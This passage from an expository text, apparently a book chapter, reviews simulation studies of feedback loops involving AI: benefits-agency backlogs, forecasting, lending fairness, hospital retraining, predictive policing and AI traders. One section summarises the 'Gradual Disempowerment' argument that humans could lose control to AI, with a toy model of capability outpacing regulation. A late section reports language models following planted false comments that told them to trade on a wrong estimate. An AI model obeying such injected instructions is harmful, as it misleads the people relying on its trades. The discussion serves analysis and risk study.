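Finally, the modeller tests whether the model roughly reproduces the agency's past and behaves sensibly in extreme cases. If flagging stopped, for example, the backlog should fall to zero and stay there. The modeller also runs a *sensitivity test*, changing the uncertain numbers to see whether the conclusion changes. Here the conclusion depends mostly on how many people appeal when nobody has checked their flag. Moving one checker adds 10 hearings and leaves 50 flags unchecked. If 60 percent of those people appealed instead of 40, there would be 10 extra appeals and the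 move would make no difference in the long run. The move helps below 60 percent and backfires above it. Before moving anyone, the agency could estimate this share from the number of flags its checkers cancel.

The agency can also use the model to look for other solutions. If it flagged 750 claims a week, it would receive 300 appeals and need only 15 checkers. The other five could hear appeals, and after eight weeks the backlog would start to fall by 50 a week.

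### When a better forecast joins the same old rules

Researchers associated with the University of Plymouth have used this method to test the effect of using machine learning for one step of a company's planning and leaving the rest to people. In *A Modeling Approach for Measuring the Performance of a Human-AI Collaborative Process*, Sankaran, Palomino and colleagues (2022) simulated a fictitious company that forecasts sales and product returns to decide how much to produce. They compared a neural network with a simple rule that adjusts a running average. The network's mean squared error was 87 percent lower than the rule's for sales and 81 percent lower for returns.

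When the researchers put both forecasts into a model of the whole company, the network reduced lost sales by only 39 percent and inventory by 6 percent. These reductions are smaller than the 87 percent fall in squared error partly because of arithmetic, since the typical error fell by only about two-thirds. The rest of the gap came from how the forecast interacted with the managers' rule of cutting extra production capacity within two months of a rush, which was too soon when another rush followed. The old method failed to anticipate drops in demand, so the company overproduced and had spare stock when demand recovered. The network followed demand closely and left much less spare stock. When the researchers extended the two months to four, lost sales fell by a further 42 percent with the network but only 10 percent with the old forecast. The network's advantage in lost sales grew from 39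 to 61 percent, and the company used only slightly more capacity than it would have with the old forecast.

The company and its data were artificial, so these percentages don't predict what a real company would gain. They do show that a rule that works well with a bad forecast can limit the gains from a good one. A company that tested only the forecast would miss this.

A second study, *Towards a System Dynamics Framework for Human-ML Decisions* (2024), used real journeys from Citi Bike, New York's bike-share scheme, to compare a neural network with a standard statistical forecast at seven stations in August 2023. Stations run out of bikes or free docks, and the operator rewards customers whose rentals or returns help prevent this. At one station, the network's squared error was about 28 percent lower for rentals and 19 percent lower for returns. But when the researchers used each forecast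 to plan deliveries and removals of bikes over four days, the plan based on the network led to 72 outages, compared with 37 for the plan based on the statistical forecast.

The network had consistently predicted too few returns, so the plan delivered bikes to a station that was already filling up. Errors accumulate in a stock, so a small consistent error is worse than larger ones that cancel out. If the forecast of returns is one bike too low every ten minutes, the station has six more bikes than planned after an hour. If the forecast alternates between two too high and two too low, its squared error is four times as large, but the station ends the hour as planned. The researchers corrected the network's bias, which barely changed its squared error, and the corrected network led to 22 percent fewer outages than the older method.

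They also simulated 432 scenarios for rewarding customers at two stations, in which the operator's sense of risk lagged behind events by 30 minutes, an hour or two hours. Rewards reduced outages in 189 scenarios, less than half of the total. The lag was 30 minutes in 89 of these, an hour in 81 and two hours in 19. In some cases, an operator that reacted late sent bikes to one station for so long that the other ran short, and then had to reverse the flow.

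These simulations started with empty stations to make differences between policies easier to see, and the researchers had only one month of data on rewards. The simulations are best treated as a way to find bad combinations before deployment. In *Towards an Evaluation of the Business Value of AI*, Sankaran (2026) brings the two studies together and concludes that AI models tested in isolation may disappoint when judged on the whole task.

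### Who gets to draw the arrows

A company can at least ask its own managers what rules they follow, but when a model covers a city or a lending market, the people who know most about its effects usually have no part in building it. Critics of Forrester's *Urban Dynamics*, a model of how cities grow and decline, objected, for example, that it reflected his and his collaborators' assumptions and neglected those of people with direct experience of city life.

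The criticism led practitioners to build models with groups of people who had a stake in the problem. *Community-based system dynamics* goes further by teaching the people affected to use the method, so that they can define the problem as well as supply information about it. For example, a bank might want to model credit scores, while borrowers might prefer to model how much money they have left at the end of the month. Martin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, recommend this approach to AI developers and cite its use in work on maternal health, food supply and alcohol abuse.

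Their own example is a simplified lending model, built to explain the method. Borrowers who repay get better credit scores and more loans, which is a reinforcing loop. Those who default get worse scores and fewer loans, which is a balancing loop because it limits further defaults. The model has two groups with the same average score of 550, but the chance of repaying is 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other. After ten simulated years, the lender either halves the minimum score for a loan or gives people with low scores longer to repay.

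Both policies raise the lender's profit by almost the same amount, so a lender that looked only at profit would have little reason to prefer either. With the lower minimum, the gap between the groups' scores keeps widening. With longer terms, both groups' scores improve, and the group less likely to repay gains more.

Martin and colleagues describe the lower minimum as harming the weaker group, but their simulation shows only that it fails to help, whereas the longer terms do help. The scores follow almost the same paths when the lender does nothing, so the gap would have widened anyway. The model also assumes that people who default leave the system and have no further effect on it, a boundary that borrowers might question.

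Working with communities takes time, and Martin and colleagues don't explain how a company with customers in every country could do it. They also warn that a precise model of a marginalised group's vulnerabilities could help someone exploit the group.

In *SYMBIOSIS*, Sethi, Martin and Klu (2025) try to make the method easier to learn. Their platform, built at Google Research, combines a library of existing models with an assistant that turns diagrams into plain language and descriptions into diagrams. They report that when their software sorted papers by the United Nations' development goals, 86 percent of the labels it assigned were correct, and it found 67 percent of the labels it should have assigned. These figures measure how well the platform organises its library, not whether communities that use it build better models or get better decisions from the institutions that affect them.

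### Diagrams drafted by language models

Stella Architect, a widely used commercial program for system dynamics, can now generate a working simulation from a written prompt, according to *LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts* (2026).

Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, tested whether 11 language models could turn text into a diagram and follow instructions. For the first test, they wrote sentences of the form "the more of these there are, the fewer of those there are", using invented nouns so that the models could not rely on what they knew about the world. Each text had only one correct diagram. For the second test, they asked for explanations of road rage and the American Revolution with a set number of variables or loops.

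The best model, GPT-4.5, passed 92.9 percent of the tests. The older GPT-4o found every link but made the same mistake in 14 of the 24 translation tests. When a sentence stated that less of one thing meant less of another, it marked the arrow with a minus, but the sign should be a plus because the two quantities move together. Human beginners often make this mistake too. When the better models failed to follow instructions, they had usually included too few feedback loops, which is a serious fault because the method is designed to find them.

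A year later, *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) used 53 tests to evaluate newer models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed 89 percent and made no mistakes in turning descriptions into diagrams. No model passed all three questions that required reasoning about indirect causes, although three questions are too few to establish much. When a test set a maximum number of links or variables, cloud-based models added links that didn't belong in 33 percent of cases, and locally run models did so in 49 percent. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with much stronger ones.

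Even a perfect score would show only that a diagram matches a text. A language model given the benefits agency's official procedures might draw a diagram that correctly shows flags, letters and hearings but omits the managers' habit of moving checkers when the backlog grows. Schoenberg and colleagues point out that some people, such as young children and those in places with little internet access, have written little of the material that language models learn from. A language model that drafts the diagram from that material could therefore repeat the problem with *Urban Dynamics* more quickly.

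### Maps of a whole society

The widest possible boundary takes in the economy, culture and government together. Jan Kulveit and colleagues draw it this way in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
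2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles, and competition pushes institutions to use it.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them.
4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. People without wages have less political influence, for example, and a government that depends on AI companies for its revenue has less reason to restrain them.

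The fourth step turns the map into a set of reinforcing loops. Because no step requires a sudden breakthrough or a hostile machine, the argument is hard to dismiss, but no single event would show that the process had begun.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in the argument is reinforcing. In his view, the argument describes a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people have historically organised, gone on strike and changed the course of new technologies. He also thinks that people's expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before anyone builds it, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

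He is right that a map without balancing loops will make collapse look close to inevitable, but adding the loops to the map doesn't make them strong. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account that need disappears. They also call for regulation and international coordination, which would be balancing loops, but they expect these to take great effort. The main disagreement is over whether opposition would form while people still had enough leverage for it to work.

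A 2026 model of an AI pause includes a loop of this kind, in which harm from AI creates public pressure for regulation and regulation slows AI down. A much simpler model shows how strong such a loop would have to be to close the gap between what AI can do and what regulators can control. Suppose the gap starts at 10 units. Each year, AI's capability rises by 20 percent of the gap and regulators' control rises by 10 percent of it. The gap then grows by a tenth every year, and capability grows exponentially. If control instead rises by 30 percent of the gap, the gap shrinks by a tenth every year and capability levels off 20 units above where it began. The outcome depends on which rate is higher. Nobody has measured either rate, and the assumption that capability grows in proportion to the gap is also a guess.

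Modellers can also continue the same chain in different directions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a path from widespread AI use to lost jobs, and then to people who cannot afford to live. Moosavihaghighi, in *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact*, begins with lost jobs but adds that unemployed people spend less, which slows the economy, and that their anger leads governments to act.

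Moosavihaghighi quantifies these loops. In the model, if the United States does nothing, the spread of cheap AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek raises American unemployment to 6.5 percent by 2035. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, reaches 0.52. With taxes on AI, retraining and employment quotas, the figures are 4.8 percent and 0.42. These projections depend on loops that a single author chose. The model uses American data from 2000 to 2024, a period that ended just before DeepSeek became widely known, so even a perfect fit to those years could not show that the loops involving DeepSeek are right.

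### Checking the modeller's choices

Critics of system dynamics have objected since *Urban Dynamics* that the modeller chooses the loops and often the numbers too, so the simulation may only return the modeller's opinions as a graph. Defenders reply that every decision relies on some theory of cause and effect, and that a diagram at least lets other people see and challenge that theory. This is a good reason to draw the diagram, but not a reason to believe the forecasts.

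Sensitivity tests partly answer the objection. They showed that the benefits agency needed to know whether more than 60 percent of people with unchecked flags would appeal. But changing the numbers cannot uncover a causal link that is missing from the model, so the modeller also needs to build rival models and compare their results with what happened.

Suppose that no checkers move, but long waits discourage people from appealing. For each week of waiting, the share who appeal falls by one percentage point. In this rival model, the backlog levels off at 3,000, with a wait of ten weeks. By then only 300 people a week appeal, and the wait deters another 100.

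After five weeks, the original model gives a backlog of 500 and the rival gives about 460, a difference that ordinary variation could easily hide. After a year, they give 5,200 and about 2,500. An agency with a year of records could tell which model was closer, but one that had just deployed the software could not. A good fit would still not prove the cause, because more accurate flags could also have made the backlog level off.

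The difference matters for what the agency does next. If people are giving up and the agency hires enough staff to hear 50 more appeals a week, the wait eventually falls to five weeks and 50 more people appeal each week. A manager who didn't know people had been giving up might conclude from the extra appeals that the software was getting worse.

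## Simulations built on lending, hospital and police records

Unlike stock-and-flow models, which can run entirely on estimates, some simulations start from real records, such as the credit scores of 300,000 Americans or the charts of intensive-care patients. Researchers add to the records a rule for how people or institutions respond to a decision, then simulate the feedback loop to see how the records would change.

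These simulations use real records but assume how people respond to a system's decisions. Credit files show who repaid, for example, but not how a loan would have changed the score of someone who never got one. A simulation like this can show that harm would follow if people responded in a certain way, and roughly how much harm in a real population. It can't show that people do respond that way, so it matters how much the conclusion changes under different assumptions.

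### When a loan lowers the borrower's score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied whether rules intended to make lending fairer help the people they are meant for. They compared Black and white borrowers using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and data on who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months. The scores run from 300 to 850.

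The researchers assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score, defaulting takes away 150, and a refusal changes nothing. If p is the chance of repaying, the average change from a loan is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

This is positive only if p is above two-thirds. The bank needs a higher repayment chance to break even: 80 percent if it loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, and about 91 percent if it loses ten times as much.

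A bank that maximises profit therefore lends only to people whose scores will rise on average, so it can't lower a group's average score. But it turns away people with a 67 to 80 percent chance of repaying, who would have gained from a loan. A rule that makes the bank lend to more of a disadvantaged group helps the group at first, but harms it once too many of the extra loans go to people with less than a 67 percent chance of repaying.

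Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 people. Twenty have a 90 percent chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 75 percent chance, 20 have a 60 percent chance and 40 have a 30 percent chance. A bank lends to the safest people first, and a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns.

| Loans | Repayment chance of the riskiest borrower | Change in the group's average score | Bank's profit (1 = one repaid loan) |
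|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +10.5 | 10 |
| 40 | 75% | +14.3 | 5 |
| 60 | 60% | +11.3 | −15 |
| 70 | 30% | +3.0 | −40 |
| 80 | 30% | −5.3 | −65 |

Without a rule, the bank makes 20 loans. A rule that raised this to 40 or 60 would leave the group better off than no rule. At 70 loans, the group's average still rises, but by less than without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call *relative harm*. At 80, the average falls, which they call *active harm*.

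*Demographic parity* requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. If the bank would otherwise lend to 80 percent of the larger group, it could comply by cutting those loans or by lending more to the smaller, disadvantaged group. When the disadvantaged group is small enough, lending more to it is cheaper, so the common rate ends up close to 80 percent and the disadvantaged group's average score falls. If the bank would otherwise lend to only half of the larger group, the same rule would help the disadvantaged group.

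With the real scores, demographic parity also lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan. It no longer did so when a default cost ten times the profit, because a more cautious bank makes fewer loans to everyone. The same rule could therefore help borrowers in one credit market and harm them in another.

*Equal opportunity* requires equal lending rates only among people who would repay. In the simulation, it changed Black borrowers' scores about as much as profit maximisation did and never lowered their average. But Liu and colleagues prove that it too can cause active harm in other populations. It can even make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without a rule. This can happen if the group is very unequal, because most of the people who would repay may have high scores and already be getting loans.

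The researchers suggest dropping the comparison between groups and choosing the lending rate that raises the disadvantaged group's scores most, within a limit on lost profit. A bank willing to give up half its profit on the group of 100 would make 40 loans. This requires a good estimate of how loans change scores, which the researchers had to assume. They chose the figures of 75 and 150 points rather than estimating them from the records. If a default lowered a score by only 75 points, loans would help borrowers with more than a 50 percent chance of repaying, but if it lowered a score by 300, that chance would have to be above 80 percent.

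The bank's data may also understate how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. In that case the bank lends the group too little, and a fairness rule can increase lending more before it does harm.

The group average also does not show the large losses of some borrowers. With 40 loans it rises by 14 points, but about seven of the 40 borrowers default and lose 150 points each.

### When a fairer rule pays the lender

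Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, used the same credit data with 500,000 simulated applicants. They asked whether a lender that accepts a cost now for fairness could be better off later. Their lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even on applicants with about an 83 percent chance of repaying.

An applicant exactly at the break-even point has a five-in-six chance of repaying, so the first loan earns the lender nothing on average. If repaying it raises the applicant's chance of repaying the next one to 90 percent, a second loan earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. If the applicant defaults, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Accepting the applicant is therefore worth about 0.33 in the next round (five-sixths of 0.4), so a lender can earn more later by accepting applicants slightly below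 its break-even point.

The researchers gave fairness a weight between 0 and 1 in the lender's objective. In the main version, being fairer meant lowering the rejection rate of the group with the higher one, Black applicants. For every weight below about 0.19, some higher weight left at least one side better off in the next round and neither worse off. At a weight of 0.19, the minimum score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the minimum for white applicants stayed the same. The 0.19 cutoff rose to 0.27 if repaying a loan added 150 points instead of 75, and fell to 0.09 if it added 37.5.

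The result reversed when fairness was defined as equal rejection rates for the two groups. The lender then narrowed the gap partly by refusing more white applicants, raising their minimum score from about 600 to 700. White applicants made up 88 percent of the population, so the lender did best in the next round by giving fairness no weight.

These comparisons count the lender's results only after scores have changed, so they leave out its losses on the first round of loans to riskier applicants. A real lender would have to take those losses before it saw any benefit.

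They also treat every accepted application as good for the applicant. Someone with a 60 percent chance of repaying loses 15 points on average by taking a loan, but in this simulation that is still better than being refused, because Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that a refusal lowers a credit score by 50 points. With this assumption, a loan is better than a refusal for anyone whose chance of repaying is above 44 percent, instead of 67 percent. Liu and colleagues left refusals out because they considered the effect of a refusal on a credit score small compared with that of a default. I find their assumption more plausible than a penalty a third as large as the one for defaulting.

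Valdrighi and colleagues also tried an extreme case in which scores never rise, and fall only after a default. As the weight on fairness increased, the lender approved more people who were likelier to default than repay, and Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell. The lender never gained financially from this, but its accuracy improved at first because it could correctly refuse people whose scores had dropped after they defaulted. The AUC of the radiotherapy model rose for much the same reason.

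A rule can also be fair at launch and become unfair later. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lending system that starts with equal approval rates and then drifts away from them as defaults lower one group's scores. The lender controls its approval threshold but not how much a default lowers a score, so it may struggle to predict the drift when designing the system.

### Hospital models retrained on the patients they helped

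If an alarm prompts doctors to save a patient, the hospital's records show dangerous symptoms followed by survival. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) calls this a *label inversion*. A model retrained on these records can then underestimate the danger, like the readmission model that flagged patients for follow-up care.

The researchers simulated this with records of about 130,000 critical-care admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They divided each set of records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict death after admission. They assumed that doctors used the model in the next period, changed some recorded deaths to survivals, retrained the model and repeated the process. They always set the model's alarm to catch 90 percent of deaths.

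In the mildest version, 5 percent of correct alarms saved the patient. After one retraining on the Boston records, AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. *Specificity*, the share of survivors who don't set off an alarm, fell from 0.44 to 0.27, which would raise false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Performance mostly levelled off after two or three retrainings.

The final version of the study appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. In it, specificity fell by 9 to 39 percent after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*. The preprint's example, a fall from 0.44 to 0.27, is a 39 percent loss, at the severe end of that range.

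The damage is surprisingly large for so few saved patients, and a less prominent assumption may explain part of it. In the main results, Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1 percent of the patients whom the model correctly rated as low-risk would die because staff gave them less attention. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients would die without the model. The model flags 90 of them, and saving 5 percent of those prevents four or five deaths. Of the 900 who would survive, the model correctly rates 396 as low-risk, and about four of those die of neglect. On these numbers the model would save hardly anyone overall.

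The deaths from neglect would also lower the AUC more than the saved lives do. Each is one of only about 100 deaths and happens to someone the model ranked as safe, whereas each saved patient is one of about 900 survivors. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining also did damage with little or no neglect, but the fall to 0.74 doesn't measure the effect of label inversion alone.

A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping, as in the heart-attack example. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation in which doctors treated some flagged patients who would otherwise have gone untreated. Whenever the treatment worked, the patient's recorded outcome was changed from bad to good. The measured AUC fell sharply as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model still predicted just as well who would become ill without treatment.

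#### Damage to other models

Label inversions can also affect models that a hospital hasn't built yet. In another part of the study, a model at Mount Sinai warned of acute kidney injury, and the hospital later used the same records to build a model that predicted death. The second model's training data contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. If 5 percent of correct kidney alarms prevented the injury, 18 of those deaths disappeared from the data, and if half of the correct alarms did, 185 disappeared.

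The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 at the lower rate and to 0.54 at the higher one. Its AUC never fell by more than about 0.03. A hospital would probably accept a slightly worse model in exchange for 185 lives, but doctors could get more false alarms from the new model without anyone knowing why.

Vaid and colleagues also simulated two models in use at once. They counted a prediction as invalid if doctors had already acted on another model's prediction for the same patient. When doctors acted on 10 percent of predictions, 259 out of 23,053 became invalid, and when they acted on 75 percent, 12,803 did. But many treatments would leave the other model's prediction roughly right, so these figures measure how often predictions would need checking, not how often they would be wrong.

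#### Why the fixes were only partial

The researchers tried to repair the training data either by adding an input that recorded whether staff had acted on a prediction for the patient, or by removing the patients for whom they had. Both methods restored some of the lost performance after retraining, but not the lost specificity. In the kidney simulation, neither made a noticeable difference when alarms prevented many injuries.

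Both fixes have drawbacks. Models tended to rely too heavily on the extra input and then did worse on new patients. Removing patients excludes many of the sickest, leaving the model fewer deaths to learn from. A hospital that doesn't know which alarms its staff acted on may also have to discard the records of every patient the model flagged.

In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* (2023), Vaid urges health systems to start tracking these patients. ACP Internist reports that the researchers also want developers to simulate their plan for updating a model at each hospital before using it there.

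Retraining can improve a model. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Researchers trained it on records from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the next six years. Its AUC averaged 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months did no better. The model that was never retrained did worst between 2020 and 2022.

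This doesn't contradict Vaid and colleagues. The admissions in the records had already happened, so the model's predictions couldn't affect them, and retraining only had to keep up with outside changes. A hospital that uses its model to make decisions faces both outside changes and changes caused by the model, and a falling AUC doesn't show which kind is responsible.

### Patrols that find crime where they go

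PredPol, which police in Los Angeles used until 2020, forecast crime from past incidents. Each recorded crime raised the forecast for its area, and the effect faded with time, as in models of earthquake aftershocks. The software used no information about residents. But its data included crimes that officers had discovered on patrol, which they could do only in the areas they patrolled.

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the effects of predictive policing by running PredPol on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They used health surveys to estimate where drug users lived. In the simulation, the software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its forecasts moved far from the estimated rates of drug use.

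*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains these loops with a simple model. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball to decide where to go, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the split of patrols eventually settles, but not necessarily at half and half. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so one neighbourhood could get nearly all the patrols through early luck.

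Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. If patrols start equal, B supplies 11 of every 21 new balls, or 52.4 percent, which matches its share of crime. But these balls raise B's share of patrols, so B supplies more than 52.4 percent of the next balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

This shift can take a very long time. If random variation is ignored, an urn that starts with one ball of each colour sends 90 percent of patrols to B only after the officer has found about 3.5 billion crimes in A. The shift is much faster if the software discards old incidents, as PredPol did, because new discoveries then make up more of its data.

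Crimes that residents report also matter, because reports come from both neighbourhoods wherever the officer goes. If these reports reflect the true crime rates, the urn model gives the following long-run results.

| Data in the urn | Share of patrols sent to B |
|---|---|
| B's true share of crime | 52.4% |
| Only crimes found on patrol | 100% |
| Patrol finds and residents' reports, weighted equally | 53.6% |
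| Only crimes found on patrol, with the correction below | 52.4% |

Equal weighting removes nearly all the error here. The loop is therefore most dangerous with crimes that few people report, such as drug use.

The researchers also ran the urn model with Oakland data, comparing the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded drug incidents, 609 and 379. The estimated rates of drug use would justify sending 56.7 percent of patrols to the first. In a simulation of 1,000 days, where each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, the first neighbourhood ended up with all the patrols. Giving residents' reports equal weight reduced the error but did not eliminate it. In that case, the formula in the table puts the first neighbourhood's share at about 60 percent.

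#### Discarding some of what patrols find

The proposed correction is to record a crime that patrols find only some of the time, with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to the other neighbourhood. If A gets 90 percent of patrols, the police record 10 percent of the crimes they find there and 90 percent of those they find in B. Patrols then add records at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times the crime rate in A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times the crime rate in B. The multiplier is the same, so the data reflect the true rates. The police record every crime that residents report.

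A police force could apply this correction without access to the software's code, since it changes only the input data. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol in 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the correction, the forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right split. With it, they stayed around the right split but were still noisy.

The correction assumes that a visit to either neighbourhood turns up crime in proportion to the true rate. If people in A use drugs on the street and people in B use them at home, officers will find more crime per visit in A, and the filter will preserve that bias. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reports are skewed too, and that their solution might not work without this assumption. The filter also corrects only the forecast, so a person arrested in A still has an arrest record even if the arrest never enters the software's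 data.

#### The reply from Los Angeles

The main contrary evidence comes from a randomised trial in parts of Los Angeles. Officers patrolled areas picked by an early version of PredPol's algorithm on randomly chosen days, and areas picked by the department's crime analysts on the other days. In 2018, Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler compared the arrests and found no significant difference in the share from each racial or ethnic group. Officers made more arrests in the places the algorithm picked, but not after the researchers adjusted for the higher crime there. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to create PredPol, although random assignment limits how much that could have affected the result.

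The trial is good evidence that using the algorithm instead of analysts did not change the racial mix of arrests, but much weaker evidence against a feedback loop. The analysts and the algorithm both relied on police records, and whatever officers found on days assigned to either method went back into those records. If a loop had distorted the records, it would have distorted both sets of patrols, and the comparison would not have revealed it. The trial also targeted burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, whereas the Oakland simulations were about drug crime. To test for the loop directly, a police force would have to assign whole districts to one method or the other for years and keep their data separate.

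## Simulated markets with AI traders

The lending and policing simulations each follow one institution whose decisions affect the data it later receives. In a financial market, each trader's decisions also affect other traders through prices. A trader who sells lowers the price a little, and other traders react to the lower price, usually without knowing who sold or why. A market can therefore fail even when every trader meets its own objective.

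Suppose ten funds hold the same share, which trades at 100. To limit its losses, each fund sells if the price falls to a set level. The levels are 99, 98, 97 and so on down to 90, and each sale lowers the price by 1. Bad news takes the price to 99. The first fund sells, which lowers the price to 98, so the second fund sells, and so on until all ten have sold and the price is 89. If the levels had been 2 apart, the first sale would still have lowered the price to 98, but the second fund would only have sold at 97, so the fall would have stopped. Each fund's rule looks prudent in both cases, so a regulator who tested the funds one at a time would miss the difference.

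*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) describes a feedback loop among AI agents that manage people's savings. Every agent follows the same steps, using the same market data and risk models. Their combined orders move prices, and the new prices feed into each agent's next risk check.

Researchers study such loops with *agent-based simulation*, in which many separate decision-makers interact and the researcher observes the overall result. AI traders in these simulations can act alike for several reasons. In *herding*, traders copy other traders and ignore their own information. With *shared models*, traders reach the same conclusion without observing each other, because they use the same software to process the same news. In *learned collusion*, each trader has learned from experience that competing less is more profitable. A remedy for one of these may not affect the others. Hiding recent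 trades, for example, might reduce herding but would make no difference to traders who all use the same model.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated a 2009 experiment that tested 32 finance professionals for herding, but used language models as the traders. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader sees the price, the past trades and a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. A white signal indicates that the asset is worth 100, and a blue signal indicates that it is worth 0. A market maker updates the price after each trade. A trader who buys on white and sells on blue is using private information, while one who buys on either signal because others have been buying is herding.

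In the simpler version of the experiment, the price already reflects everything that past trades reveal, so traders always do best to follow their private signal. On average, the four language models did so in 61 percent of decisions and the professionals in 46 percent. The models differed widely, from 98 percent for Llama 3 to 37 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which often traded on one signal and did not trade on the other. The professionals herded in about 5 percent of decisions, and the models never did.

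The second version makes herding profitable. There is now only a 15 percent chance that news has changed the asset's value, which otherwise stays at 50. Traders who receive a signal know that there has been news. The market maker lacks this information, so it raises the price too slowly after a run of purchases. The models followed their private signals in 97 percent of decisions and again never herded. The professionals followed theirs in 51 percent and herded in about 6 percent.

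This independence cost the models money. In one session, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored these trades and valued the asset at 70 on a white signal and 30 on a blue one, so it chose to sell on blue. A trader who considered them would have valued the asset at 96 on white and 83 on blue, and bought on either signal. About 37 percent of the models' decisions offered an opportunity like this.

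Hansen and Lee then added guidance on how to make the most profitable decision, to stand in for the tuning a bank would probably do before letting a model trade. With this guidance, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 in the experiment's currency. Part of the increase came from having more chances to herd profitably, but trading firms still have good reason to tune their models. The finding that language models herd less than people applies to models without such tuning.

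The models' good judgement also depended on familiar labels. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, they followed their signals 99 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, the rate fell to 51 percent, and the models traded the wrong way on both signals in a quarter of decisions.

### Sharing a model or a supplier

In the herding experiment, each trader draws a separate signal, so traders who follow their own signals often disagree. Real traders may all read the same news, in which case they can make the same trades even if they ignore one another. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that markets can work well even when individual traders are naive, but only if their errors are independent. Traders who run the same model may make the same errors.

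Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similar the errors are. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios, removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain, and compared what was left. If these leftovers have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average across N traders is

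(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Ten independent traders would reduce the variance to about 0.002, but ten traders like these would reduce it only to about 0.011.

More capable models had more similar leftovers, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this holds generally, a regulator could not remove the risk by requiring firms to buy from different suppliers. The evidence is limited, though, because the 21 pairs compared came from only seven models.

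Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments in each round, which all claimed that the available estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42 percent of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in this market, moved the price in the right direction.

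The false comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how well they followed bad instructions. Each simulated market contained only one language model, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture would have been steadier.

A more ordinary danger of sharing a supplier is that everyone can lose the service at once. In June 2026, a US export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, abruptly cutting off Europe. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, described this in a speech reported in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. Users got one model back weeks later. Any funds trading with either model would have had to change their methods on the same day.

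### A run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2025 ECB working paper, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can redeem early for a payment of 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so each withdrawal hurts those who stay. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

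2s × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

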